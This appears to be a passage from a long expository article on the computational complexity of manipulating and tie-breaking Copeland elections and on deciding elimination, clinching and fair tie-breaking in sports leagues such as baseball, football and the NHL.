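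A tie value of 1 also makes nominations easier to plan. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* studies whether a given party could win when each party chooses one nominee. With only two voters and α = 1, a candidate can become the sole winner exactly when every other party has a potential nominee whom that candidate beats, which is quick to check. For any smaller α, the problem is NP-complete, even if no party has more than two potential nominees.

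### Bribing voters and changing the field

A briber who can rewrite a limited number of ballots faces an NP-hard problem at every tie value, as Faliszewski and colleagues proved in the paper that introduced the α notation. In their construction, the briber can bribe k voters, and the briber's favorite trails two front-runners by 2k − 1 votes each. Rewriting one ballot changes a margin by at most two votes, so the briber must use every bribe on a voter who ranks both front-runners above the favorite. The favorite also trails 3k other candidates by one vote each, and each of these voters ranks at most three of those candidates above the favorite. The briber must therefore find k voters whose sets of three cover all 3k candidates without overlapping, which is itself an NP-complete problem. The number of voters is odd, so no two candidates can tie and the value of α makes no difference.

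The same paper covers control, in which the organizer, or chair, changes who runs or who votes. The tie value matters in one case, when the chair may add as many new candidates as necessary to help a favorite. If α is 0 or 1, each newcomer gives the favorite either a full point or nothing. Newcomers who give nothing are no use to the chair, who adds all the others, since they can't help any existing rival more than they help the favorite. The chair then drops any who outscore the favorite and repeats the check. If a tie is worth half a point, a newcomer who ties the favorite may lose to one rival and beat another, which hurts the favorite against the rival who wins and helps it against the rival who loses. The chair has to weigh all these effects together, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

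Stopping a candidate from winning is easier, because the chair needs only one rival to catch or overtake the target. For each possible rival, the chair adds the newcomers who give that rival the biggest gain over the target. But Copeland's rule with α between 0 and 1 was the first natural rule with a quickly computed winner for which every standard form of control to make a favorite win was NP-hard. Under plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, control through candidates is hard, but a chair can easily work out which voters to add or remove.

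Researchers have since defined 44 standard types of control, and some pairs of them are the same problem under a given rule. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* compares the types under seven rules, including Llull's and Copeland's, and reports 64 new pairs that always have the same answer and 1,901 that don't.

### A chair who breaks the ties

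If the rules leave ties to the chair's judgement, the chair can manipulate a tied result without adding or removing anyone. Nicholas Mattei, Nina Narodytska and Toby Walsh examine this case in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*. Many committees give their chair a casting vote, and many elections have a vague tie-breaking rule or none. Other manipulators have to guess how people will vote, but the chair breaks ties after the ballots are in.

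If the chair only picks among the candidates with the top Copeland score, there is nothing to compute. Breaking tied contests before adding up the scores gives the chair more power. Suppose six voters rank six candidates as follows:

- P-A-B-C-D-E and P-C-B-A-D-E
- A-B-C-D-E-P and C-B-A-D-E-P
- D-E-P-A-B-C and D-E-P-C-B-A

P beats A, B and C, each of those three beats D and E, and D and E both beat P, all by 4–2. D beats E 6–0. The three contests among A, B and C are tied 3–3. The chair wants P to win.

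| What the chair does with the three ties | P | A | B | C | D | E | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each side half a point | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | P, A, B and C |
| Follows one order, A then B then C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Settles each separately: A over B, B over C, C over A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | P, A, B and C |
| Gives neither side anything | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | P |

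If the chair breaks ties using a single order of the candidates, whichever of A, B and C ranks highest wins both of its tied contests and finishes on 4 points, ahead of P. A chair who can settle each contest separately can instead arrange a cycle among A, B and C, so that each wins one and loses one. P then shares first place, and the chair can choose P if also allowed to break ties in the final score. A chair who can set the tie value α can make P win outright by choosing any value below ½.

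All these calculations are quick. If the chair breaks ties with a single order, that order works like one extra ballot that counts only in the tied contests, so the method of Bartholdi and colleagues finds the best one. If the chair settles ties one at a time, a different quick method works. If the chair chooses the tie value α, each rival sets an upper or lower limit on it, and the chair only has to check whether any value satisfies all the limits.

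Some rules do make the chair's task hard. Under instant-runoff voting, the chair may have to break a tie at each elimination, and each decision affects the later rounds. Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh show that even two tie-breaking decisions can be enough to make the task hard. Their example is a rule that eliminates the half of the field with the most last-place votes, then elects the remaining candidate with the most first-place votes. A large tie at the cutoff leaves the chair with a huge number of possible groups to keep, and finding one that elects the chair's favorite is NP-complete. Copeland's rule lacks this protection, so it has to come from a fixed tie-breaking rule.

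### Drawing lots

Breaking ties by lot takes the choice away from the chair. It also makes manipulation harder to compute, because a manipulator now cares how many candidates share the top score. The ballot C-A-B-D found above puts C in a three-way tie, with a one-in-three chance of winning. The ballot C-D-A-B leaves A with only one win, so C ties with B alone and has a one-in-two chance. The method of Bartholdi and colleagues accepts either ballot, since it checks only that no candidate scores higher than C.

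Svetlana Obraztsova and Edith Elkind proved that, under Copeland's rule with random tie-breaking, it is NP-complete to decide whether one voter can give a candidate at least a given chance of winning. The difficulty depends on the number of candidates, since a voter ranking four candidates has only 24 ballots to compare.

### How much protection hardness gives

An NP-hardness proof shows only that some elections are difficult to manipulate. The rest may be easy, and most manipulators would be satisfied with a rough method that usually works. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded both points in their original paper, but replied that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem has the same limit, since it proves only that some elections are open to manipulation, not how many. That is a fair theoretical point, but it doesn't help an organiser who wants to know whether a particular election is safe. Mattei,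 Narodytska and Walsh also point to a series of studies suggesting that manipulation is often easy on average.

Faliszewski and colleagues defend worst-case proofs as a necessary first step, because a problem with a quick method for every case can't be hard on average. They add that the studies of typical cases assumed particular distributions of votes. They also had in mind software agents that may hold hundreds of elections a minute, where nobody could check each one for tampering and an agent would have little time to work out how to manipulate the result. Their argument is stronger for such agents than for a city council or a sports league.

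Real manipulators don't know everyone's ballot, and having less information can make the problem harder. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) considers a voter who knows the other ballots except for the order of at most ten pairs of candidates on each, and who wants a ballot that works whatever those orders are. Finding one is co-NP-hard for a single voter under plain Copeland at every tie value, so a quick method for it would again give a quick method for every problem in NP. With full information, the simple method above is enough.

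Real preferences are also more orderly than the ones in these proofs. Voters in a political election may rank candidates by their distance along a left–right line, which rules out many of the ballots that the proofs use. *On the Complexity of Constructive Control under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences* (2020) shows that choosing which voters to add or remove becomes NP-hard again for every α when preferences depart only slightly from this pattern, with some voters following one line and the rest following another.

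*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) examines how much voters in a large electorate must agree before a dissatisfied group can no longer change the result, rather than worst cases. It measures agreement with a concentration parameter, where 0 means that voters have no common leaning. For Copeland's rule with three candidates, the critical level can be anywhere from 0 to ¼, depending on the rule for breaking score ties. The credit for a tied contest doesn't affect the paper's main results.

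## Working out who can still finish first

Late in a season, supporters ask whether any set of results in the remaining games would put their team in first place. Mathematicians call this the elimination problem, and it is a version of the manipulator's question. Conversely, a team has clinched a place when no set of remaining results can take it away. Neither elimination nor clinching depends on probability, so a team that needs twenty upsets to finish first has not been eliminated.

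### Handing out the remaining wins

A team can't finish first if a rival already has more wins than the team would have after winning all its remaining games. Princeton University's programming assignment *Baseball Elimination* uses a four-team division to show that a team can pass this check and still be unable to finish first. Baseball games always have a winner, so each remaining game between two rivals adds a win to one of them.

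| Team | Wins | Games left | v. Atlanta | v. Philadelphia | v. New York | v. Montreal | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 83 | 8 | – | 1 | 6 | 1 | 91 |
| Philadelphia | 80 | 3 | 1 | – | 0 | 2 | 83 |
| New York | 78 | 6 | 6 | 0 | – | 0 | 84 |
| Montreal | 77 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | 80 |

Montreal is out, because it can reach only 80 wins and Atlanta already has 83. Philadelphia is also out, even though it can reach 83. Atlanta would have to lose all eight of its remaining games for Philadelphia to tie it, and six of those are against New York, which would then have 84 wins. New York can still finish first, although it has two fewer wins than Philadelphia.

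The general method assumes the team wins all its remaining games, then looks for results in the other games that keep every rival from passing it. Philadelphia would finish with 83 wins. Seven of the remaining games don't involve Philadelphia. Six are between Atlanta and New York, and one is between Atlanta and Montreal. To stay at or below 83 wins, Atlanta can't win again, New York can win at most five more games, and Montreal at most six. Montreal can beat Atlanta, and New York can win five of its games, but whichever team wins the sixth would pass Philadelphia, so Philadelphia can't finish first.

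The same test gives New York 84 wins and leaves four games among the other three teams. Atlanta can win one more game without passing 84, Philadelphia four and Montreal seven, so the four games can be played without any team finishing ahead of New York.

With more teams, a first attempt at assigning wins can fail even though a solution exists, because it gave an early win to a team that needed the room for a later one. The standard remedy is to treat the wins as a flow through a network of pipes. A pipe runs from the start to each pair of rivals, with a capacity equal to the games they have left against each other. Two pipes run from each pair, one to each team. Another runs from each team to the finish, with a capacity equal to the wins that team still has room for. In the talk *Baseball Elimination*, Wayne credits Schwartz with proving in 1966 that the team being tested can still finish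 first exactly when the network can carry every game from start to finish.

A computer fills the network one win at a time. If both teams in a game are full, it gives the win to one of them and reassigns one of that team's earlier wins to the opponent in that earlier game. That opponent may have to give up a win in turn, and the chain continues until it reaches a team with room. Each chain places one more game, so the work grows slowly with the size of the league.

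If no chain reaches a team with room, the teams that the chains did reach explain the elimination. For Philadelphia, those are Atlanta and New York. Together they have 161 wins and six games left against each other, so they will finish with at least 167 wins, an average of 83½, and one of them must reach 84. Hoffman and Rivlin proved that every eliminated team has an explanation of this kind.

The explanation can be useful when an eliminated team still seems to have a chance in the standings. On 30 August 1996, New York led the division with 75 wins, while Detroit had 49 wins and 27 games left, so it could reach at most 76. The other four teams had 278 wins between them and 27 games left against one another, so they would finish with at least 305 wins in total, an average of 76¼. At least one of them therefore had to reach 77, and Detroit could not finish first.

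Wayne also found that one cut-off applies to the whole league. A team is out exactly when its best possible total falls below the cut-off, which is 84 wins in the four-team example. If a group of teams must average more wins than Philadelphia's best total, then any team whose best total is no higher than Philadelphia's is also out. If that team belongs to the group, removing it only raises the group's average. Ranking by winning percentage can therefore mislead about who is still in contention, since it puts Philadelphia (.503) ahead of New York (.500).

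### What a draw does to the method

The flow method requires the total number of points awarded to be the same in every game. With two points for a win and one for a draw, the total is always two, split 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2. In *Football Elimination is Hard to Decide Under the 3–Point–Rule*, Bernholt, Gülich and colleagues treat such a game as two baseball games between the same teams, and the network works as before.

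With three points for a win, a game is worth three points in total if somebody wins but only two if it is drawn. Suppose Red and Blue have one game left, against each other. Red can take two more points without passing our team, and Blue can't take any. With two points for a win, our team shares first place if Red wins. With three, a win gives Red too many points, and a draw gives Blue one too many. Our team is out, but the network might still show that it can finish first, because it could send both points from a draw to Red.

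Kern and Paulusma (1999), in *The New FIFA Rules Are Hard*, point out that the pipes would need a gap in their capacity, because a team can take zero, one or three points from a game but not two. They show that flow problems with such gaps are NP-complete.

Bernholt and colleagues proved that elimination itself is NP-complete under three points for a win, using the same kind of logic puzzle as the proof for second-order Copeland. If every unplayed game is first counted as a draw, changing a draw to a win gives the winner two more points and takes one from the loser. A team with one point too many must therefore lose a game, which gives its opponent two points. If that opponent was already at its limit, it must now lose two games, which gives two more teams two points each. The number of teams over the limit can keep doubling in this way. Under the old system of two points for a win, the winner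 would gain one point and the loser would lose one, so the excess would move from team to team without growing.

In the proof, each variable in the puzzle has a team at the top of such a tree with one point too many. That team must lose to one of two opponents, which stand for "true" and "false", and the excess points then use up the room of every team at the bottom of that opponent's side. Each condition also has a team with one point too many, which must lose to one of three bottom teams, and that bottom team must still have room. Our team can finish first exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition.

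No team in this construction has more than three games left. If every team has at most two, the problem is easy, because the remaining games link the teams in lines and rings. The method counts every unplayed game as a draw and starts with a team at the end of a line, which has one game left. A team that is one point too high must lose that game, a team with room for two more points can win it, and a team in between should draw. The method then moves to the next team. For a ring, it tries all three results of one game, each of which turns the ring into a line.

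Kern and Paulusma worked out exactly which points systems are easy. In terms of the tie value α, there are three:

| Tie value α | Example (win–draw–loss) | Can a team still finish first? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–0–0 | Easy: call every other game a draw, and no rival gains anything |
| Between 0 and ½ | 3–1–0 in football, 6–1–0 in the board game Stratego | NP-complete |
| ½ | 2–1–0, chess, the usual Copeland rule | Easy: the flow method |
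| Between ½ and 1 | 3–2–0 | NP-complete |
| 1 | 1–1–0 | Easy: ignore draws, since a win for either side gives the rivals less |

Elections raise the same question when some ballots are incomplete. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, consider ballots that each leave the order of at most one pair of candidates open. Deciding whether a candidate can still win is easy for α = 0 and α = 1, and they list it as NP-complete for every value in between. The NP-completeness claim seems too broad at α = ½. Each contest then splits exactly one point between two candidates in half-point steps, and each ballot can go either way without affecting the others, so the flow method should still work. If ballots can leave two pairs open, the two choices on a ballot may depend on each other, and the problem is NP-complete even for α = 0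 and α = 1.

### Lower places and level totals

Conference title games take two teams, so a team may need only second place. The test for this assumes that one rival passes the team by winning all its remaining games, runs the flow method on the other teams, and repeats this for each rival. In a 16-team conference that means 15 tests. With more places, the number of combinations of rivals to test grows quickly. Christensen, Knudsen and Larsen, in *Soccer Is Harder Than Football*, cite a proof by McCormick that the problem becomes NP-complete, even without draws, when the number of places has no fixed limit.

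Under any points system, it is easy to check whether a team has clinched first place. The check compares the team's total if it loses every remaining game with each rival's total if that rival wins all of its own. Each rival can be checked separately because one finishing ahead is enough to deny the team first place. Guarantees of lower places are harder to check, since several rivals must pass the team together and may have to play one another. Christensen and colleagues proved that with three points for a win, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a team is safe from finishing last. A set of results that puts the team last can be checked quickly, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no such set exists.

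Tie-breakers add another layer. If goal difference separates level teams, it is simple to handle while the team still has a game to play, because the score of that game could be anything. Devriesere, Goossens and Spieksma (2025), in *Beyond Round Robin*, apply this to the Champions League, in which 36 clubs now play eight matches each and the top eight go straight to the last 16. Their integer program, a set of equations whose unknowns must be whole numbers, gives each remaining match exactly one of three results and counts the rivals that finish above a given club:

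- To test for elimination, the club wins its remaining matches by huge scores, so only rivals with more points finish above it. If at least eight must do so whatever happens, the club can't reach the top eight.
- To test for clinching, the club loses by huge scores, so rivals level on points finish above it too. If no more than seven can do so, the club is safe.

After a club's last match, its goal difference is fixed, but its rivals' may still change. Christensen and colleagues show that this case is NP-complete even if we know who will win every remaining game but not the scores. In their construction, every extra goal that pulls one rival down pushes another up, and the problem is to find scores that keep enough rivals below the club.

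A head-to-head record is harder to use in advance because it depends on which teams are tied. A team that has beaten a rival would win a two-way tie with it, but another team could join the tie and change the comparison, as Oregon would have done to Indiana in the 2026 Big Ten race by beating Washington. To clinch, a team must therefore be safe in every group of tied teams that could still form.

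### A solver for the National Hockey League

The National Hockey League (NHL) has most of these complications at once. Sixteen of its 32 teams reach the playoffs, the top three from each of four divisions and two "wild cards" from each half of the league. A win is worth two points, but a team that loses in overtime or a shootout gets one, so the two teams can earn two or three points between them. The league separates teams level on points with seven tie-breakers, applied in order: percentage of possible points, wins in regulation time, regulation and overtime wins combined, total wins, head-to-head points, goal difference and goals scored.

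Sometimes the early tie-breakers settle a place in advance. After the games of 15 April 2024, Washington and Detroit both had 89 points and one game left. Washington had 31 regulation wins to Detroit's 27, so Detroit couldn't catch up on that measure. If Washington won, it would take the last playoff place in its half of the league, whatever Detroit did.

Booth, Brubaker and Andrist (2026), in *A Constraint Programming Approach for n-Day Lookahead Playoff Clinching in the NHL*, look for a counter-example, meaning a set of results that would leave the team out. They use constraint programming, in which the programmer writes down the rules that a solution must obey and a general-purpose solver searches for one. The program works in four steps:

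1. Assume that the team loses all its remaining games in regulation time, which is the worst case.
2. Search for results in the other games that keep it out of the playoffs, using points and the tie-breakers based on wins.
3. If teams are still level, guess their order, then check the guess against their head-to-head points. If those are level too, look for scores that would produce the guessed order.
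4. If the guess turns out to be impossible, rule out that combination and search again.

The search continues until it finds a valid counter-example, which means the team hasn't clinched, or runs out of possibilities, which means it has. The program uses guesses because the head-to-head rule applies to the whole group of tied teams, and a separate rule for every possible group would slow the search badly. They are seldom needed. In 3,132 checks over four seasons, the program had to look for scores 19 times and ruled out a wrong guess 15 times.

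Fans usually want to know what has to happen tonight for their team to clinch. Each game has six possible results (a win or a loss in regulation, overtime or a shootout), so ten games have about 60 million combinations. The program can skip some of these because a team that clinches when a rival loses in a shootout also clinches when that rival loses in regulation. This shortcut works only when the rival's opponent is out of the race, because otherwise a worse result for the rival helps another competitor.

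Booth and colleagues tested the program on the 2024–25 season, allowing 30 minutes for each search on a laptop:

| Days ahead | Searches | Unfinished after 30 minutes | Median time of the others | Conditions in the longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 17.5 seconds | 10 |
| 2 | 73 | 3 | 44.5 seconds | 27 |
| 3 | 101 | 35 | 87.4 seconds | 65 |

In the slowest one-day search, run without a time limit, the program took just over seven hours to work out how Boston could clinch on 9 March 2023, and the answer had 27 conditions. That is too slow for a daily announcement, but it was an outlier. The program's answers for the current day and one day ahead matched all the scenarios the NHL had published for the four seasons. In one scenario, for 15 April 2025, Montreal would clinch unless Columbus beat Philadelphia in regulation.

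### Scenario lists and simulated seasons

College football conferences have far fewer games to consider. The Big Ten's 18 teams can play at most nine league games on the last weekend, and each game has a winner, so there are at most 512 combinations of results. A computer can try them all, or even the 262,144 combinations for the last two weekends, so NP-hardness doesn't matter at this size.

Some tie-breakers need information that nobody has yet. Associated Press' *6-way race for Big Ten title* (2026) lists what each contender needed before the last weekend of the season. In the Big 12, Brigham Young would go through on common opponents if it won and Texas Tech lost, and otherwise Texas Tech would go through. In the American Conference, UTSA was 6–1 and three teams were 5–2. UTSA could miss the title game only if it lost and at least two of the three won. Computer ratings would then decide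 the place, and the conference could not say in advance which team they would favor.

Analysts often simulate the rest of the season instead. The Yardstick's *Path to the title game* (2026) did this 10,000 times for each conference, deciding each game at random according to the odds and then applying the conference's tie-breakers. It gave Iowa a 22% chance of reaching the Big Ten title game. With a win over Nebraska, Iowa's chance was 84% if USC also beat UCLA and 20% if USC didn't. Iowa and USC both won, but Iowa missed the title game on tie-breakers. Unlike a list of combinations, estimates like these show a fan which other games to watch.

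The same page gave UTSA a 100% chance and called it "In" because it had reached the title game in every run. But the Associated Press list shows that UTSA hadn't clinched. A UTSA defeat and two wins by the chasing teams were plausible enough that the combination must have come up in many of the runs. Presumably the simulated ratings favored UTSA every time. The 100% therefore depended on a forecast of the ratings.

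Even with the tie-breakers fully known, a simulation can't prove that an outcome is impossible. If an event has a chance of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 runs will miss it about 37% of the time. In *Probabilistic Copeland Tournaments*, Saarinen, Goldsmith and Tovey describe a round robin in which one team can share first place only by winning all of its coin-toss games, which number two fewer than the teams. With 20 teams, its chance is 1 in 262,144, and 10,000 runs would miss it about 96% of the time. Each extra team doubles the number of runs needed for the same chance of seeing it. The flow method can quickly determine whether the chance is zero, provided that games can't be drawn.

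Calculating a team's exact chance of finishing first is much harder. Saarinen and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete, even if every game's result is either certain or a coin toss. That makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle when even finding one may be difficult.

These results describe the worst cases, and real seasons are usually easier. Baumeister and Hogrebe (2022), in *On the Average-Case Complexity of Predicting Round-Robin Tournaments*, prove that an existing method finds the exact chance of winning the title in a reasonable average time if the number of games left per team is limited. They assume that coin tosses decided the games already played, which tends to make the calculation harder because the teams stay close together and more of them are still in contention. In the experiments they cite, real seasons took less time. The method covers finishing first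 on points alone, so a conference would still have to add its own tie-breakers.

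## What a fair tie-breaker can and cannot do

People expect a tie-breaker to be fair when it ranks competitors with equal wins. But mathematicians have proved that some of the conditions that seem to make a method fair conflict with one another. Their results also explain why so many organisers start by counting wins.

### The case for counting wins

In 1980 the economist Ariel Rubinstein proved that, when every pair plays once and every game has a winner, counting wins is the only way of ranking that meets three simple conditions. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, summarise them:

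- Anonymity: the ranking does not depend on the competitors' names.
- Positive responsiveness: if two competitors are level and one of them turns a loss into a win, it moves ahead of the other.
- Independence of irrelevant matches: the order of two competitors does not depend on games in which neither of them played.

A tie-breaker that uses only wins and losses must therefore break one of these conditions when it separates competitors with equal wins.

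The four-candidate election above shows how this happens. A and B have two wins each, and A beat B. Suppose that D had beaten C. A, B and D would then have two wins each, all three would have beaten C, and they would form a cycle. They would differ only in name, so anonymity requires them to be level. The contest between C and D involves neither A nor B, so by independence A and B must also be level in the real election, where C won. Head-to-head and second-order Copeland both put A ahead there, so both violate independence.

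Independence is easy to defend when everyone has met the same opponents, but much harder when some pairs never meet. Csató's *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) gives an example with four teams, in which A plays B, B plays C, C plays D, and D plays A. Every game is a draw except the one between C and D. If C wins, B has drawn with a winner and A with a loser, and their results are otherwise the same, so B has done slightly better. If D wins, A has done slightly better. The order of A and B therefore ought to depend on a game that neither of them played.

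Csató's other condition, self-consistency, makes this precise. A competitor that gets the same results as another against stronger opponents, or better results against equally strong ones, must rank higher, and the ranking itself determines who is strong. Csató proves that no method satisfies both self-consistency and independence when schedules can be incomplete. Counting wins satisfies independence and leaves A and B level whoever wins the other game. In a complete round robin, counting wins satisfies both conditions.

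### Ties that no rule can break

Rubinstein's theorem covers only wins and losses. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that a tie-breaker that treats competitors alike cannot always return a complete order, whatever information about the competition it uses, including scores and full ballots.

A tie-breaker that ignores team names and uses only the results cannot break every tie. Suppose four teams play a round robin in which every game ends 1–0. E beats F, F beats G, G beats E, and all three beat H. Now rename E as F, F as G, and G as E. The list of results is the same, so the rule must return the same order. If that order has E above F, the renaming puts F above G, and a second renaming puts G above E. No order can satisfy all three. Starting with F above E leads to the same contradiction, so the rule must leave E, F and G tied.

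Feys calls competitors interchangeable if some renaming turns one into the other and leaves all the results unchanged. Feys's orbit partition groups interchangeable competitors together and separates all others. It is the only grouping that does both, which follows almost directly from the definition. In the example, E, F and G form one group, and H is alone.

To turn these groups into a full ranking, the organiser has to order the members of each group, and also order the groups themselves wherever the original standings left them tied. These added orders make up what Feys calls a completion. Feys shows that every tie-breaker that keeps each group's members next to one another is the orbit partition plus some completion, and describes the completion as arbitrary.

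That is right for the order within a group, but it goes too far for the order of the groups. In one of Feys's own examples, all eight voters put the same two of four candidates in the top two places. Feys starts with all four level, finds two groups of two, and counts eight possible rankings, none "more honestly justified than the others". Four of the eight put the bottom pair first, against the wishes of every voter. The groups show which candidates can be told apart from the ballots, but not who did better, and an organiser can often give good reasons for the order of the groups.

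The reasons may still conflict. In the four-candidate election, A and B are not interchangeable, because A beat B. Head-to-head puts A first, but the Borda count puts B first. Both methods treat the candidates alike, so Feys's theorem does not help to choose between the methods.

Exact symmetry is very rare when a tie-breaker can use scores or large numbers of votes, because the numbers have to match as well as the winners. It is much more common when the tie-breaker can use only wins and losses, so a league that excludes scores will more often have ties that its tie-breakers can't resolve.

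### A draw, a rating or a shared title

Feys lists four options for organizers when the results leave a tie. They can let the tie stand, favor someone by name or seeding, use chance, or bring in other information. Hardly anyone defends alphabetical order, but there are serious arguments for all the other options.

Drawing lots gives each tied team the same chance, which is the closest thing to equal treatment when only one team can win. It is quick, anyone can watch it, and no team can improve its chances in the draw by playing differently. But one team gets everything for no reason connected with the season. That is easier to accept between interchangeable teams than between teams whose results differ, so the case for a draw is strongest when it is the last tie-breaker, as it is in the SEC and most chess federations.

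A rating suits an organiser who wants to pick the stronger team and thinks a few league games are a poor guide to strength. But the league title then no longer depends only on league games, as in the ACC since 2026.

A playoff game also brings in new information. After John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut 70–68 in the final set at Wimbledon in 2010, the tournament eventually capped the final set at 12–12 and added a short playoff. Feys points out that the playoff is a separate contest, so the games already played still don't decide the match. But it lets the players settle the tie themselves, and most people would prefer that to a draw when there is time.

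Sharing the title describes a tie most accurately and adds nothing to the results. The winners can share a trophy or prize money, but a single playoff place still requires a tie-breaker, as in the Big Ten's rule for co-champions.

### When other teams' games decide

Many college football tie-breakers violate Rubinstein's independence condition, because games between other teams can reverse the order of two tied teams. For example, a tie between K and L may be broken by comparing their opponents' combined records. If the result of a game between a team that only K played and a team that only L played is reversed, the difference between those records changes by two wins.

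The restart rule, which sends the remaining teams back to head-to-head after a team drops out, can have the same effect. Suppose K, L and M are tied for one place at 6–3 in the SEC. L beat M, and K played neither of them. R and S are the only opponents all three have played, and R finished higher in the standings than S. K also played T.

| | v. R | v. S | K v. T | Who goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
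| First version | M won, K and L lost | K and L won, M lost | K lost | M |
| Second version | M won, K and L lost | L won, K and M lost | K won | L |

In the first version, none of the three teams has beaten both of the others, and each is 1–1 against R and S. The next step compares their results against R, and M goes through because it is the only one that beat R. In the second version, K is 0–2 against R and S and drops out. The SEC then restarts the procedure with L and M, and L goes through because it beat M. K's record is 6–3 in both versions, and all of L's and M's results are the same.

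The objection is that L and M had no control over K's games. K's opponents may have had nothing left to play for or rested their best players. People generally expect a comparison between two teams to depend on what those teams did.

When teams don't all play each other, a fair tie-breaker can't depend only on the tied teams' own games. Csató's example shows that ignoring other teams' games means ignoring how good the opponents were. Csató quotes an earlier study of scoring methods that calls this independence "a property one would rather not have" when competitors face different opponents. Duke's place in the 2025 ACC title game looks fairer when opponents' strength is counted, since Duke had beaten slightly stronger league opponents than Miami had and lost to stronger ones.

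This reply justifies adjusting for opponents, but not everything in the rules. In the example with K, L and M, the SEC uses K's games to decide whether L's win over M counts, not to judge how strong S and T are. If the SEC carried on down its list instead of restarting, M would go through in both versions, and third teams' games would matter less. But once the tie had come down to L and M, M would go through despite having lost to L. There is no way to avoid this choice altogether, because if the winner of every two-team comparison always ranked higher, whoever else was tied, cycles would make a full ranking impossible.

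Even a complete round robin isn't perfectly equal if home advantage matters. Hungary's top football division has 12 clubs that meet three times, so each season six clubs play 17 home games and six play 16. Csató, Fűrész and Havran (2026), in *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments*, describe two seasons in which this may have mattered. In 2017–18, Balmazújváros and Diósgyőr both finished on 36 points. Balmazújváros had played one home game fewer and had the better goal difference, but was relegated because the league breaks ties first by number of wins, which makes a draw worth slightly less than a third of a win. In 2025–26, Győr won the title by one point over Ferencváros, after hosting two of their three meetings. Ferencváros would have won on tie-breakers if they had been level on points.

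The same study looked for a general effect in 396 club seasons from Hungary, Scotland and Serbia. It estimated how much each club's pattern of home and away games changed its average chance of winning, and found no significant effect on points. But a typical difference was only 0.8 percentage points a game, or about a tenth of a win over 11 games, which would be hard to detect given the ordinary luck in football. The effect seems larger in chess. Csató and colleagues cite a study of Swiss tournaments in which players with one extra game as White scored significantly more points. In the 11-round Grand Swiss events, the advantage was worth more than a draw.

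### Losing on purpose and fixing games

Copeland's rule gives a team no reason to throw a game for its own benefit. Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out in *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* that losing on purpose only lowers a team's own win count. A team still has no reason to do it under any tie-breaker that orders only teams with equal records, because a team that isn't already winning the tournament has at most as many wins as the leaders, and throwing a game puts it behind them.

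The protection against deliberate losing disappears if finishing lower brings a better reward in the next stage. At the 2012 London Olympics, badminton pairs played in groups and then in a knockout. An upset gave one of the strongest pairs a low seeding, so other pairs that had already qualified preferred to lose their last group game to avoid meeting that pair until later. The organisers disqualified four pairs for trying to lose. Conference title games can create a milder version of the problem, because a team already sure of a playoff place risks an extra defeat by reaching the title game.

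Two teams working together can gain even when first place is all that matters. Altman and colleagues proved that this is possible under any rule that never uses chance and always picks an undefeated team when there is one. In the cycle of E, F and G, each of which beat every team outside the cycle, at least two of the three don't win the title. One of those two beat the other. If it had lost that game on purpose, its partner would have been undefeated and won the title.

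Breaking ties at random reduces what two teams can gain by fixing their game, but can't remove it. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, measure this gain as the increase in the two teams' combined chance of winning the tournament. When three teams beat each other in a cycle, their chances add up to at most 1, so some pair has at most 2/3 between them. If the winner of that pair's game loses it on purpose, the other team becomes undefeated. Any rule that always picks an undefeated team then raises the pair's combined chance to 1, a gain of at least 1/3.

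A knockout with a random bracket limits the gain from fixing a match to exactly this amount. A fix can help a pair only if the two meet and the one that would have won their match would have lost a later one. For each such bracket, Schneider and colleagues find two others in which the fix makes no difference.

Copeland's rule is far more vulnerable, whatever the tie-breaker. Put an odd number of teams, n, in a circle, and let each beat the next (n − 1)/2 teams clockwise. All n teams have the same number of wins. Their chances of winning the tie-breaker add up to 1, so some pair of neighbours has at most 2/n between them. If the one that won their game had thrown it, the other would be the sole leader. The pair's gain is at least

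1 − 2/n,

which is 88% for 17 teams.

| How the winner emerges from the results | What some pair can gain |
|---|---|
| Random knockout bracket | At most 1/3, the lowest possible |
| Llull's 1299 procedure, with the candidates in random order | Close to 1/2 or more in a large field |
| Most wins, with any tie-breaker | Close to 1 in a large field |

A season in which every team ties is unlikely, but the same match-fixing can also work in an ordinary season. If three teams would share the lead and the tie-breaker favors one, the other two can gain by reversing the result of their game, because one of them then finishes one win ahead of everyone else. They need to know this before they play, so the risk is greatest on the last day of the season.

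A tie-breaker contributed to the best-known case, at the 1982 World Cup. Algeria had finished its group games with two wins and a loss. Austria had two wins, West Germany had a win and a loss, and they played each other in the last game. Two teams would advance. A West German win would leave three teams with two wins each, in a cycle, and goal difference would decide which two went through. A narrow win would send both West Germany and Austria through, a large one would eliminate Austria, and a draw or loss would eliminate West Germany. West Germany scored early, and neither side tried very hard after that. Organisers now play the last two games in each group at the same time, so teams are less certain of the result they need.

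For a group of k teams, no rule can hold the gain below (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which approaches 1/2 as k grows. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would achieve this bound. Schvartzman (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, disproved the conjecture by showing that no rule can hold the gain to 1/2 for very large groups, and designed a rule that holds it to 2/3 for groups of any size.

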